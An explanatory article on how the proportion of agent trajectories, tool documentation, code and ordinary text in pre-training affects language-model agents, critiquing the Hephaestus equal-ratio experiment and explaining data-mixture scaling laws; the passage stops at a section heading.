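# How the mix of agent, code and text data in pre-training shapes language-model agents

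## What is a data mixture, and why does it matter for agents?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, called the corpus, made up of web pages, books, program code, mathematics and, in recent years, records of software operating other software. The data mixture is the share of training tokens (words or fragments of words) that comes from each kind of source. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. A program called the harness carries out the model's actions, such as searching the web, editing files or querying a booking system, and returns the results to the model.

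Developers who want a good agent have to decide how much of the corpus should concern tool use. Ordinary corpora contain very little tool-use data, and under a fixed token budget, adding more leaves less room for everything else. The best-known answer comes from *Hephaestus* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which found that agent data, code and ordinary text should come in roughly equal parts.

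### Next-token training and loss

A base model learns by predicting the next token in a text, over trillions of tokens. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.30 for 10%, and zero for 100%.

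Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the loss for a whole training text as an average over its positions:

L = −(1/M) · Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives it after all the earlier tokens. Each mₜ is 1 or 0, and M is the number of positions where it is 1. Setting mₜ to 0 is called loss masking. The model still receives that token as context for later predictions, but it is not trained to predict the token itself. Pre-training usually sets every mₜ to 1. This is harmless for an encyclopedia article but awkward for agent data, because much of an agent's record is output that the agent did not write.

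### The stages of training

Pre-training starts from random parameters and uses most of the training tokens. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, targeted mixture. Continual pre-training is a broader term for any further next-token training of a pre-trained model on new data. These stages produce a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example conversations and trajectories, normally computing the loss only on the model's side of each example. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes last, the model attempts tasks itself and training rewards the successful attempts. SFT and RL together are called post-training.

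The Alice AI Team at Yandex describes a similar sequence in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), with general pre-training on 17.5 trillion tokens, two stages that lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and a separate stage of reasoning and agent data, followed by SFT and RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA used up to 500 billion tokens for mid-training and 100 billion for what they call full SFT.

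Each stage has its own mixture, so a percentage means little unless you know which stage it refers to. Trajectories made up about 50 billion tokens, or 10%, of the NVIDIA mid-training run. The same number of tokens would be less than 0.3% of a pre-training run as long as Yandex's.

### Text, code and agent data

Ordinary text needs little explanation: "Fog is common on the banks of the Tagus in winter" would do as a sample. A sample of code might be a two-line function:

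```
def to_fahrenheit(c):
    return c * 9 / 5 + 32
```

Agent data is any training text about acting through tools, and it comes in several forms. One is tool documentation, such as this description of an invented weather service:

```
get_forecast(city, date)
Returns the forecast high in °C and the chance of rain.
city: name of the city, required
date: YYYY-MM-DD, required
```

A tool call puts the description to use. The model writes `get_forecast(city="Lisbon", date="2026-03-04")`, and the harness returns a tool response, `{"high_c": 17, "rain": 0.7}`.

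A trajectory is a sequence of many such steps. Suppose the task is to fix a wrong invoice total. The model lists the project's files and gets four names back. It opens `invoice.py`, notes that the code adds tax twice, and deletes a line. It runs the tests, and the environment returns `1 failed: test_discount`. The model swaps two operations, runs the tests again, gets `12 passed`, and reports the fix. Real trajectories are often longer. On the harder database tasks that Yandex generated for training, the model that produced the trajectories averaged about 27 steps.

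In some corpora, the agent data also includes web pages that merely resemble documentation or trajectories. The agent portion in *Hephaestus* includes many such pages, whereas NVIDIA's 10% consists only of trajectories. The recommended third and the recommended tenth therefore differ in the kind of data they include as well as the amount.

Text and code are plentiful on the web, but agent trajectories are scarce because hardly anyone publishes every command and response involved in completing a task. Singhal and colleagues note that pre-training corpora, including NVIDIA's own, usually contain almost no agent interactions. Trajectories are also expensive to produce. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) point out in *SPT* that a valid trajectory requires a working task environment, actual execution and a check of the outcome, so the cost grows with each tool and task that developers want to cover.

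Documentation, by contrast, is plentiful. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge about tools as scattered across developer pages, manuals, PDFs, code repositories and interface specifications, most of which never appear as clean demonstrations. The supply of written instructions is also growing fast. Sun and colleagues counted 170,226 "skills", packages of reusable instructions that people write for AI agents, on the software registry npm in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June.

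### Dividing a fixed budget

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of non-negative weights, one for each kind of data, that add up to one. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that kind. With three kinds of data, choosing two weights determines the third.

Computing costs rise with the number of tokens, so developers generally fix the total first. Take a budget of 100 billion tokens, and let text and code split equally whatever agent data leaves over:

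| Agent share | Agent tokens | Text tokens | Code tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 10% | 10 billion | 45 billion | 45 billion |
| 36% | 36 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| 60% | 60 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |

Raising the agent share from 10% to 36% removes 13 billion tokens of text and 13 billion of code. A developer could instead take all 26 billion from ordinary text, which would probably produce a different model. An experiment that varies only the agent share can't show which of the two cuts hurt the model.

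Shares are measured in tokens, not documents, and the two can differ a good deal. In the MidTool corpus, recorded runs and trajectories built from real tools together make up 9% of the tokens but under 4% of the samples, because each one is long. When data is limited, a larger share also means repeating it more often. NVIDIA had 39.4 billion distinct trajectory tokens, so a 10% share of 500 billion tokens meant showing the model each one about 1.3 times. A 36% share would have required more than four passes.

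Under the survey's definition, the best mixture gives the trained model the lowest loss on text kept out of training. Finding it directly would require training a full model on every candidate mixture, which would take too much compute, so researchers compare mixtures in small proxy runs and extrapolate.

### The basic scaling law

The tool for extrapolating is the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

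L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) calls E the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large the model and the corpus. A/N^α is the added loss from having a small model, and B/D^β is the added loss from having little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

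Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this fit with data read off a chart in the original paper. The published constants matched those data poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because, as later emerged, the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The replication's values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.36 and 0.20, which add up to a loss of about 2.37. Doubling the tokens lowers the loss to 2.33, while doubling the parameters instead lowers it to 2.30.

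The returns from adding data diminish steeply. For any model size, the formula gives a drop in loss of 0.10 when the corpus grows from 10 to 20 billion tokens, but only 0.008 when it grows from 90 to 100 billion. If each kind of data follows a curve of roughly that shape, the first few billion tokens of tool documentation should help far more than the last few billion tokens of a huge web corpus. This is the basic intuition for mixing data. The formula cannot be used to confirm this, because D counts all tokens alike. Newer laws, such as those in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), address this by including each kind of data's share of the mixture as a variable.

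How far to trust the basic law depends on the use. Schaeffer and colleagues found the parameter counts in the original work ambiguous by up to 15%. They kept the formula, varied its inputs, and confirmed the main practical result, that the best model for a given amount of computing gets about 20 training tokens per parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula itself. Adding the two penalties assumes that model size and data do not interact, but the researchers measured an interaction across their whole grid of runs. Raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k removes most of the error. On their own grid, it cut the average error for the runs furthest beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. Choosing a mixture for a large model from tiny ones also requires extrapolation, so the correction matters more here than it would for estimating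 a missing point within the fitted range.

### Before fine-tuning, or during it?

Most models learn to use tools in post-training. The case for starting earlier rests partly on claims about the limits of fine-tuning. *Hephaestus* (Jiang et al.) relies on the hypothesis that a model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, while fine-tuning mainly teaches form, and it warns that heavy fine-tuning can damage performance outside agent tasks. MidTool adds that if tool use is left entirely to post-training, the model must learn to recognise tools, fill in arguments, ask for missing information and plan several steps, all from comparatively narrow examples.

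They also tested how much of the gain came from extra training alone. A 4-billion-parameter base model scored 39.7% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, after SFT. Adding 20 billion tokens of tool-centred mid-training before the same SFT raised the score to 50.3%, while the same number of tokens from a general corpus raised it only to 43.1%. Extra training alone therefore explains about a third of the gain. Yandex had a similar experience. Its model lagged a comparable one on most agent benchmarks until the team added tool-use trajectories to pre-training, after which RL also ran more stably and reached a higher level.

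One explanation is that a model learns less well when its training data changes abruptly from one kind to another. Emmy Liu, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong, in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), found that mid-training helped most when its mixture resembled the later supervised fine-tuning data more closely than the original corpus did. The relation was strongest in their smaller models. The gain was negligible for some pairings of data and task.

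Still, there are decent reasons to wait until SFT to add agent data, since SFT can match the format in which the agent will eventually work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and agentic search whose research, software and terminal trajectories went into SFT, and it reports that a mismatch between training format and working environment does substantial harm. The mixture also mattered during SFT, where fine-tuning on agent data alone did worse than fine-tuning on agent and general examples together.

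Trajectories are also poorly suited to pre-training. Pre-training usually handles 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a long trajectory, and it applies no loss masking. When Singhal and colleagues trained on tool responses as well as the model's own actions, the model scored about 10 points lower after SFT on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They compromise by using trajectories in mid-training with tool responses masked. They limit trajectories to 10–15% of the mixture because too much SFT-like data can reduce the gains from later RL.

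Much of this dispute is about trajectories. The objections to early trajectories hardly apply to documentation, which is ordinary prose and code and needs no masking. It is still unclear whether the same tokens would help more in a longer SFT stage, and Singhal and colleagues say they did not run that comparison.

### Agent skill, generalisation and general ability

A mixture can improve a model's specialist ability, generalisation or general ability, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others. Specialist ability is skill at agent tasks such as calling tools or repairing software. Generalisation is success with tools, tasks or harnesses unlike those in the training data. General ability covers knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language outside agent work.

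MidTool includes an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one ingredient at a time. A model mid-trained on filtered web, PDF and code data plus trajectories built from real tools scored 47.6% on BFCL, compared with 39.7% without mid-training. On MCP-Universe, where the agent must work with live and often unfamiliar tool servers, the same model scored 6.8, compared with 13.2 without mid-training. Both MCP-Universe scores are low enough for chance to play a part, but the drop suggests that mid-training can improve specialist ability while weakening generalisation. The harness alone can also change scores substantially. One NVIDIA model without mid-training solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified in a harness called OpenHands and 42.1% in Codex.

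Training on agent data may also weaken general performance. Sun and colleagues found that mid-training a 3-billion-parameter model on trajectories raised its average on four agent benchmarks from 21.4 to 28.5 after function-calling SFT, while its average on six general benchmarks fell from 72.3 to 70.3.

Such measurement is harder with base models because most of them cannot yet complete an agent task. Researchers therefore use benchmark loss, which is the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. If a model's probability for the right tool call rises from 2% to 10%, its accuracy may stay at zero, but its benchmark loss falls from 3.9 to 2.3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers predicted benchmark loss from the amount of computing, then converted the loss into accuracy with a fitted S-shaped curve. Their forecast for their largest model was only slightly too low,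 and they chose their data mixture by a similar method.

Yandex's team found that plain held-out loss was a poor predictor of how models ranked on benchmarks. The *Hephaestus* experiments used benchmark loss, measuring agent skill on three function-calling benchmarks and general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They had no separate measure of generalisation.

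## How was the equal ratio of agent, code and text data found?

The equal ratio comes from one experiment on very small models. Yuchen Zhuang and colleagues at Amazon and the Georgia Institute of Technology posted it in February 2025 as part of the larger *Hephaestus* project. They built a corpus called Hephaestus-Forge, trained small models on eight mixtures of agent data, text and code, and used the best mixture to train Hephaestus, a model with 8 billion parameters. Only the small models give direct evidence for the ratio, but the corpus also matters because the recommended 36% share refers to this particular agent data.

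### Building the corpus

Hephaestus-Forge contains 103 billion tokens of agent data covering 76,537 APIs. An API is a set of functions that one program offers to others, so an agent can use it as a tool. Zhuang and colleagues began with seed data that they considered high quality. To find documentation, they followed links from the websites of 1,400 public APIs to 37,753 more pages, and from those to another 83,468. They searched the results for words such as "doc" and "guide". They took trajectories from over 60 public repositories, covering function calls, web navigation and instructions for household robots. They also ran existing agent programs on simulated tasks and recorded each action with the response it got. Finally, they had language models write documentation for APIs that appeared in code snippets.

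The listed seed sources add up to about 10.6 billion tokens. Code snippets that call APIs make up 6.1 billion of these, so more than half of the total could also count as code. Records of agents at work are much scarcer. ToolBench, one of the bigger collections of tool-use dialogues, contributes 0.5 billion tokens, and many of the other collections contribute a few million or less.

To get from there to 103 billion, the researchers retrieved the web pages most similar to the seed documents. They measured similarity with an encoder, a model that turns a document into a list of numbers so that similar documents get similar lists. This produced about 200 billion tokens, many of them irrelevant.

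The researchers then filtered the retrieved samples. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, labelled 71,473 of them and judged 53% of those relevant to agents. The researchers used these labels to train a fastText classifier, a simple and very fast program that judges a page by its words and short word sequences. They ranked the remaining pages by score and kept the top ones, about 80 billion tokens. The seed lists and the retrieved pages together total roughly 91 billion tokens. The machine-written documentation is not listed separately and may account for the other 12 billion.

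On 20,000 samples that Claude also labelled, the classifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 91%. It caught most of the pages that Claude labelled relevant, but about one in six of the pages it accepted was general text. If the same rate holds for tokens, around 13 billion of the 80 billion accepted tokens are general text. For example, the classifier accepted a page from the radio station 99ROCK telling listeners how to tune in by app or smart speaker. The researchers suspect that terms like "iOS" and "Google Play" misled it.

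Zhuang and colleagues' examples of good retrievals include a six-step guide to building a toy kitchen out of cardboard and a manual for adding events to a tablet's calendar. Both fit the project's definition of agent data, which in the labelling prompt included any text that describes a sequence of steps towards a goal. At least 78% of the "agent data" in Hephaestus-Forge is retrieved web text of this sort.

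### The mixing experiment

Zhuang and colleagues trained models of 45 million to 650 million parameters on 50 tokens per parameter, or 2.25 billion tokens for the smallest model and 32.5 billion for the largest. To imitate continual pre-training, they used more than the 20 tokens per parameter recommended in the Chinchilla work.

At each model size, the researchers fixed the total number of tokens and varied the agent share over eight values (17, 26, 36, 46, 55, 65, 75 and 84%), reducing text and code in proportion as it rose. They then measured loss on three tool-use benchmarks (API-Bank, API-Bench and NexusRaven) and on MMLU, a general knowledge test. They plotted loss against the amount of computing, with one curve per agent share, and concluded that an agent share of about 36% was best. The remaining 64% gives text and code 32% each if split equally, which makes the ratio of agent, code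 and text data roughly 1:1:1.

The eight mixtures were widely spaced, so even if the one with 36% agent data was truly the best of them, the optimum could lie anywhere between the neighbouring values of 26% and 46%. The researchers report no repeated runs, so it's hard to know whether the gaps between neighbouring curves are bigger than the random variation between two runs of the same mixture. They also didn't test agent shares below 17%, such as 10% or zero.

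### Why the formula cannot find an optimum

Zhuang and colleagues describe the relation between agent share and loss with a power law:

L = c + k·x^α

Here L is the loss, x is the agent share, and c, k and α are constants that the researchers fit to the results. No choice of constants puts the lowest point of this curve at 36%, because a curve of this form only goes in one direction. Its slope is k·α·x^(α−1), and for positive x the sign of the slope depends only on k and α, which don't change along the curve. With c = 1, k = 0.3 and α = −0.5, for example, the loss is 1.73 at a share of 17%, 1.50 at 36% and 1.33 at 84%, so the best mixture has as much agent data as possible. With k = −0.3 instead, the best mixture has as little as possible.

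A curve with a dip needs at least two effects pulling against each other, for example:

L = c + k₁·x^(−a) + k₂·(1 − x)^(−b)

The k₁ term penalizes having too little agent data, and the k₂ term penalizes having too little of everything else. With a and b both at 0.5 and k₁ at 0.42 times k₂, loss is lowest when agent data makes up 36% of the mix. Doubling k₁ raises that share to 47%. The best share therefore depends on how much weight tool skill gets relative to general ability.

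The researchers probably did not use their formula to find the best ratio. Their chart has computing on the horizontal axis, and a power law in computing would be standard. If so, they fitted one curve per agent share and compared the eight curves by eye or by value. That would be reasonable, but it isn't what they wrote, since they define x as the agent share. It would also weaken their claim, because it shows only that one of eight mixtures did best in models of up to 650 million parameters. They assumed, without testing it, that the ranking holds for a model twelve times larger.

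Zhuang and colleagues also do not make clear which loss the 36% mixture minimises. They show an overall loss and separate results for API-Bench, NexusRaven and MMLU, but do not explain how they combined the benchmarks into the overall loss. A plain average of all four benchmarks would count tool skill three times as heavily as general knowledge.

### What else changed along with the agent share

An ideal experiment would vary only the agent share. Here, several other factors either changed along with it or stayed fixed when they should have changed.

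Text and code shrank in proportion, so the ratio between them was the same in all eight mixtures, and the experiment provides no evidence about which ratio works best. Zhuang and colleagues do not give the starting ratio in their description of the experiment, but if text and code started out equal, the researchers chose the 1:1 ratio between them. A mixture with 36% agent data, 48% text and 16% code might have done better or worse.

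The kind of agent data changed along with its share, because the researchers began with seed data and then added retrieved web pages. If the 17% mixture contained only seed data and the amount of seed data then stayed fixed, seed data would make up 47% of the agent tokens in the 36% mixture and only 20% in the 84% mixture. Beyond 36%, the models were therefore getting more and more craft tutorials and filter errors. The loss may have started rising because there was too much agent data, or because the added data was worse. A cleaner design would have kept the proportions of seed and retrieved data constant. With better data, the best agent share might well be higher.

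I​n my view the starting point matters most of all.

The small models began with random parameters, whereas Hephaestus began as Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. A new model needs text and code to learn language, but Llama 3 needs them mainly to avoid forgetting what it has learned, which is the purpose of replay. There is no obvious reason why the best share of text and code should be the same in both cases, and training on more tokens per parameter doesn't remove the difference between them.

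A smaller worry is that some of the seed data comes from the same sources as the three tool-use benchmarks in the mixing experiment, which are API-Bank, NexusRaven and the Gorilla project's API-Bench. Zhuang and colleagues say they excluded all evaluation data from training, and a string-matching check found no overlap with their target tasks, so the seed data presumably includes only training portions from these sources. These portions total only about 11 million tokens, but training data from the same source as a test tends to lower the loss on that test more than other data does.

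### The 8-billion-parameter model

Zhuang and colleagues trained Hephaestus in two stages of continual pre-training, followed by fine-tuning. Stage I used all of Hephaestus-Forge, with agent data balanced against text and code. Stage II used the seed data. They split training this way because of the "stability gap", a temporary loss of old skills when a model's training data changes abruptly. Stage I was meant to ease the model into agent data before the more concentrated Stage II. Both stages computed the loss on every token, including tool responses.

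Because of stage II, the total exposure was far from 1:1:1. Stage I took 7.7 days on 128 GPUs and stage II took 3.4 days. If the number of tokens was proportional to training time, agent data made up about 56% of the tokens in continual pre-training. The researchers also report the same batch size and number of steps for both stages, which would put the agent share at 68% if the sequences were equally long. Under these two estimates, text and code each made up between 16% and 22%. These are rough estimates, and code's share may have been slightly higher because the researchers' training diagram lists some ordinary code among the stage II sources.

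For comparison, the researchers gave plain Llama 3 8B the same fine-tuning without any continual pre-training. They tested the models on AgentBench, which puts an agent into six environments and combines the results into one score, and on version 2 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. They also trained versions of Hephaestus with one ingredient missing or degraded:

| Model, after the same fine-tuning | AgentBench | BFCL-v2 |
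|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no continual pre-training | 2.07 | 62.12 |
| Hephaestus | 2.29 | 70.78 |
| Hephaestus, stage I only | 2.00 | 64.23 |
| Hephaestus, unfiltered web pages | 2.10 | 59.34 |
| Hephaestus, no retrieved web pages | 1.99 | 49.86 |

Hephaestus beat the control on both benchmarks, and its gain in function calling is the more convincing. On one part of BFCL-v2, where the model has to choose among several functions, Hephaestus scored 79.5 and the control 45.5. On BFCL-v3, a newer version, the overall gain was two or three points (the researchers give Hephaestus 50.59 in one table and 51.59 in another). Within BFCL-v3, Hephaestus did better than the control on tasks that take several turns (9.6 against 2.6) but worse on functions contributed by real users (60.1 against 66.8).

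The AgentBench gain comes from two of the six environments. Scores rose from 29.7 to 41.7 on database tasks and from 32 to 46 on household tasks. In the other four, which cover operating systems, knowledge graphs, web browsing and web shopping, Hephaestus scored 1.4 to 4.1 points below the control. All the household scores are even numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 tasks, so the 14-point gain would be about seven tasks. The household tasks also come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of chores and one of the environments where the researchers recorded trajectories for the seed data.

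Continual pre-training on Hephaestus-Forge seems to help other models too. With Mistral 7B in place of Llama 3, the same procedure raised the AgentBench score after fine-tuning by 0.4. The mixture was unchanged, though, so this result doesn't show whether 36% is the right share.

### What the ablations imply about the ratio

Zhuang and colleagues did not train an 8B model at any other ratio to compare with the equal one. The ablations are the closest available comparison, and their results are unfavorable to the equal ratio.

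Only the version that stopped after stage I followed the recommended mixture throughout its continual pre-training. It scored 2 points above the control on BFCL-v2 and slightly below it on AgentBench. The researchers call the loss from dropping stage II slight, but dropping it removed three quarters of the BFCL-v2 gain and all of the AgentBench gain. Most of the benefit therefore appeared only after stage II, which was largely agent data. Stage I may have made stage II more effective, but there is no run with stage II alone to test this.

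Removing the retrieved web pages was worse. That model scored 12 points lower on BFCL-v2 than the control, which had no continual pre-training. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the seed data dominates without the web pages and the model learns its specific patterns. They point to the household and shopping tasks, where the seed data has many similar trajectories and the model without web pages did better. That holds for the base models, which scored 48 on the household tasks without the web pages and 30 with them. After fine-tuning the pattern reversed, and the scores were 38 without the web pages and 46 with them.

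This ablation lowered the agent share, since removing 80 billion tokens left far less agent data. But it also changed the kind of agent data, and the researchers do not state whether other text replaced the removed tokens, so the ablation can't show the effect of a lower ratio alone.

The filter also mattered, because with unfiltered pages the BFCL-v2 score fell by 11 points, to below the control. So at the 8B scale, the quality of the retrieved pages made a bigger difference than the entire gain from continual pre-training. The best percentage for agent data of one quality is a weak guide to the best percentage for another, and a developer with cleaner data or real trajectories would probably find a different number.

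### Comparison with specialist models

Zhuang and colleagues also argue that broad pre-training helps a model generalise. They compared Hephaestus with other teams' models fine-tuned for particular agent skills. Groq-8B-Tool-Use and ToolACE-8B specialise in function calling, and AgentLM-7B in interactive tasks like those in AgentBench.

| Model | AgentBench | BFCL-v3 | BFCL-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
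| Hephaestus | 2.29 | 51.59 | 70.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, same fine-tuning | 2.07 | 48.52 | 62.12 |
| Groq-8B-Tool-Use | 1.27 | 30.44 | 89.06 |
| AgentLM-7B | 2.36 | 16.67 | 19.18 |
| ToolACE-8B | 1.48 | 58.20 | 91.41 |

Hephaestus does not come first on any of the three benchmarks, but it never does badly. The specialist models do well on the tasks they specialize in and often do much worse on others. AgentLM has the best AgentBench score by a small margin, but its BFCL-v2 score is less than a third of Hephaestus's. ToolACE scores well above Hephaestus on both function-calling tests but well below it on AgentBench.

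Hephaestus's even results probably come mostly from its fine-tuning data, a blend of general conversations, single-tool calls and multi-turn planning. The control model was fine-tuned on the same blend without continual pre-training, and its results are about as even but slightly lower. Continual pre-training then adds a moderate gain. The specialists also started from different models. The researchers describe them as further fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, but AgentLM dates from 2023, before Llama 3 existed.

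### Effects on general ability

The equal ratio is also supposed to protect general ability, and the evidence for this is mildly favourable. Zhuang and colleagues measured accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval and HumanEval+) and reasoning puzzles (BBH). They also measured loss, where lower is better, on instruction following (IFEval), common sense (HellaSwag), MMLU and BBH.

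| Model | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 43.1% | 0.573 |
| Hephaestus, base | 45.3% | 0.591 |
| Llama 3 8B, same fine-tuning | 49.3% | 0.795 |
| Hephaestus, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 0.592 |

Before fine-tuning, continual pre-training raised the mathematics score from 42.0% to 46.0% and HumanEval from 37.2% to 41.1%, but lowered BBH from 61.3% to 58.4%. All four losses rose slightly. The MMLU loss, the only measure of general ability in the mixing experiment, went from 0.526 to 0.536. These small changes suggest that the model kept most of its general ability, while it improved somewhat in mathematics and code and got somewhat worse at reasoning.

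After fine-tuning, Hephaestus compares much better with the control on loss than on accuracy. The control's losses rose sharply during fine-tuning while Hephaestus's barely changed, yet their average accuracy is almost the same. On BBH, the one benchmark with both measures, Hephaestus has lower loss (0.369 against 0.503) but also lower accuracy (56.7% against 59.6%). This casts some doubt on the equal ratio, which was selected using benchmark loss.

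None of these results show that a third of text and a third of code were needed to preserve general ability. A model trained on half or twice as much agent data might have preserved it equally well. Fine-tuning data seems to have mattered far more than the ratio. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with Meta's own fine-tuning, averaged 66.9% on the same four accuracy tests.

### Publication and later work

The study by Zhuang and colleagues appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a major conference on language processing, with the same abstract as the preprint. Replicating it would take some effort, because the researchers link to their seed sources but not to the 80 billion tokens of filtered web pages. As of November 2025, the paper's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, had no model or dataset linked to it.

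Later work has taken up the general idea of pre-training on agent data more than the equal ratio itself. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2026) argues that post-training a general-purpose model asks too much at once, since the model has to learn how agents behave while also learning to match expert demonstrations. It proposes a stage of continual pre-training on agent data for research agents. In *ToolCPT*, Yang, Lu and colleagues similarly argue that neglecting tool knowledge early in training limits how well agents use unfamiliar tools. Neither abstract reports a test of the equal ratio, and there seems to be no published replication of the mixing experiment. Zhuang and colleagues left larger models, which they could not afford at the time, to future work.

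## How do scaling laws predict the best mixture from small runs?

The Hephaestus experiment compared eight mixtures and kept the best one. With the same kind of runs, researchers can fit a mixture law, which is a scaling law with each data type's share as a variable, to small models. They can then calculate which mixture gives the lowest loss, even if nobody has tried it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

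Take only two kinds of data, agent data with share x and general data with share 1 − x, and suppose that small runs produced these two curves (the numbers are made up):

agent loss = 0.4 + 0.1·x^(−0.5)

general loss = 0.6 + 0.1·(1 − x)^(−0.5)

More agent data lowers the agent loss, by less and less as x grows, and raises the general loss. To pick one mixture, the developer has to add the two losses, weighting the agent loss by w and the general loss by 1 − w.

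At the best share, moving a few tokens from one kind of data to the other lowers one weighted loss by exactly as much as it raises the other. In symbols, w·x^(−1.5) = (1 − w)·(1 − x)^(−1.5), which rearranges to:

x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(2/3)

A weight of 0.3 on agent loss gives a best share of 36%. A weight of 0.5 gives 50%, and 0.75 gives 68%.

The constants 0.4 and 0.6 drop out and the curves are the same in all three cases, so the best share rises from 36% to 68% only because w changes. No experiment can measure w, because it expresses how much the developer cares about agent work compared with everything else. The best share therefore depends on a value judgement as well as on data. Developers often don't make that judgement deliberately. For example, averaging three tool-use benchmarks with MMLU, as the Hephaestus team may have done, sets w to 0.75.

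The loss curve is also very flat near its minimum. With w = 0.3, the total loss is 0.677 at the best share, 0.680 at a share of 26% and 0.679 at 46%. Missing the best share by ten points in either direction raises the loss by less than half a percent, and real mixture laws often make larger prediction errors than that.

### Training the small models

With real data the curves are unknown, and each kind of data can affect every target. For example, code may well help a model write tool calls. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues at Apple describe a general procedure. They call each kind of data a domain, and any text on which they want low loss a target. A target can be one of the domains or a dataset that the models never train on. They fit a separate law for each target.

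Their main language experiment used SlimPajama, a public corpus with seven domains: arXiv papers, books, GitHub code, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, and two collections of web pages called C4 and Common Crawl.

They chose mixtures from an evenly spaced grid in which every domain gets at least a set share, such as 10%. With that minimum and steps of ten percentage points, a grid for agent data, code and text would have 36 mixtures, spread across the triangle of possible shares. The eight Hephaestus mixtures all lie on one line through that triangle because their ratio of text to code is fixed.

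Shukor and colleagues then trained models of four sizes on between 4 and 46 billion tokens. They used 60 mixtures at 412 million parameters, 40 each at 834 million and 1.1 billion, and 20 at 1.4 billion. They kept the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, constant. With a constant rate, a run stopped halfway is equivalent to a finished run of half the length, so they could record the loss on every target at many points in each run and treat each point as a separate result. This equivalence does not hold when developers lower the rate towards the end of a run, as they normally do.

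The small runs took about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly four times as many as training the largest model used to test the law, which had 7 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens. The method saves computation only when the final model is much bigger. By the same counting rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the small runs would add 0.4% to that total.

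### The additive and joint laws

The simpler of their two formulas is the additive law:

L = E + 1/(C₁·h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k·h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The floor E and the last two terms, the size and data penalties, come from the Chinchilla law. The new term is a penalty for the mixture, where h₁ to h_k are the shares of the k domains. C measures how useful a domain is for the target, and γ sets how its contribution grows with its share. If γ is 0.5, quadrupling a domain's share doubles its contribution. The mixture penalty shrinks as the sum in the brackets grows.

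The additive law predicts the same best mixture at every scale. The mixture shares appear in a separate term from model size N and data size D, so making the model larger lowers the predicted loss of every mixture by the same amount. This does not change how the mixtures rank.

The joint law lets the mixture affect the other two penalties as well:

L = E + 1/(C₁·h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k·h_k^γ_k) + A(h)/N^α + B(h)/D^β

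A(h) and B(h) now vary with the mixture. Each is a weighted sum of the shares raised to a fitted power, for example A(h) = (a₁·h₁ + … + a_k·h_k)^γ_A. A mixture can therefore be good for small models and mediocre for large ones. In another example with invented numbers, mixture P has a mixture penalty of 0.30 and a size penalty of 0.40 on a small model, while mixture Q has 0.32 and 0.36. Q is better, with a total of 0.68 against 0.70. On a model large enough to cut both size penalties to a quarter, P is better, with a total of 0.40 against 0.41. The additive law cannot represent this reversal, because it gives P and Q the same size penalty.

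The joint law is more flexible than the additive law but has more constants to fit, 17 instead of 11 with three domains and 33 instead of 19 with seven. Fitting means searching for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. A search over 33 constants easily gets stuck at a poor answer that no small change improves, so Shukor and colleagues start from random points and add random jumps.

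After the fit, finding the best mixture takes almost no computing. The search starts from some mixture. Each step multiplies every domain's share by a factor, which is larger for domains where raising the share would lower the predicted loss more, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. In the invented two-curve example, with w = 0.3 and a step size of 5, the agent share goes from 50% to 43%, then 40%, and settles at 36%. When there are several targets, the search uses the sum of their laws, weighted if some targets matter more.

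### How accurate the forecasts were

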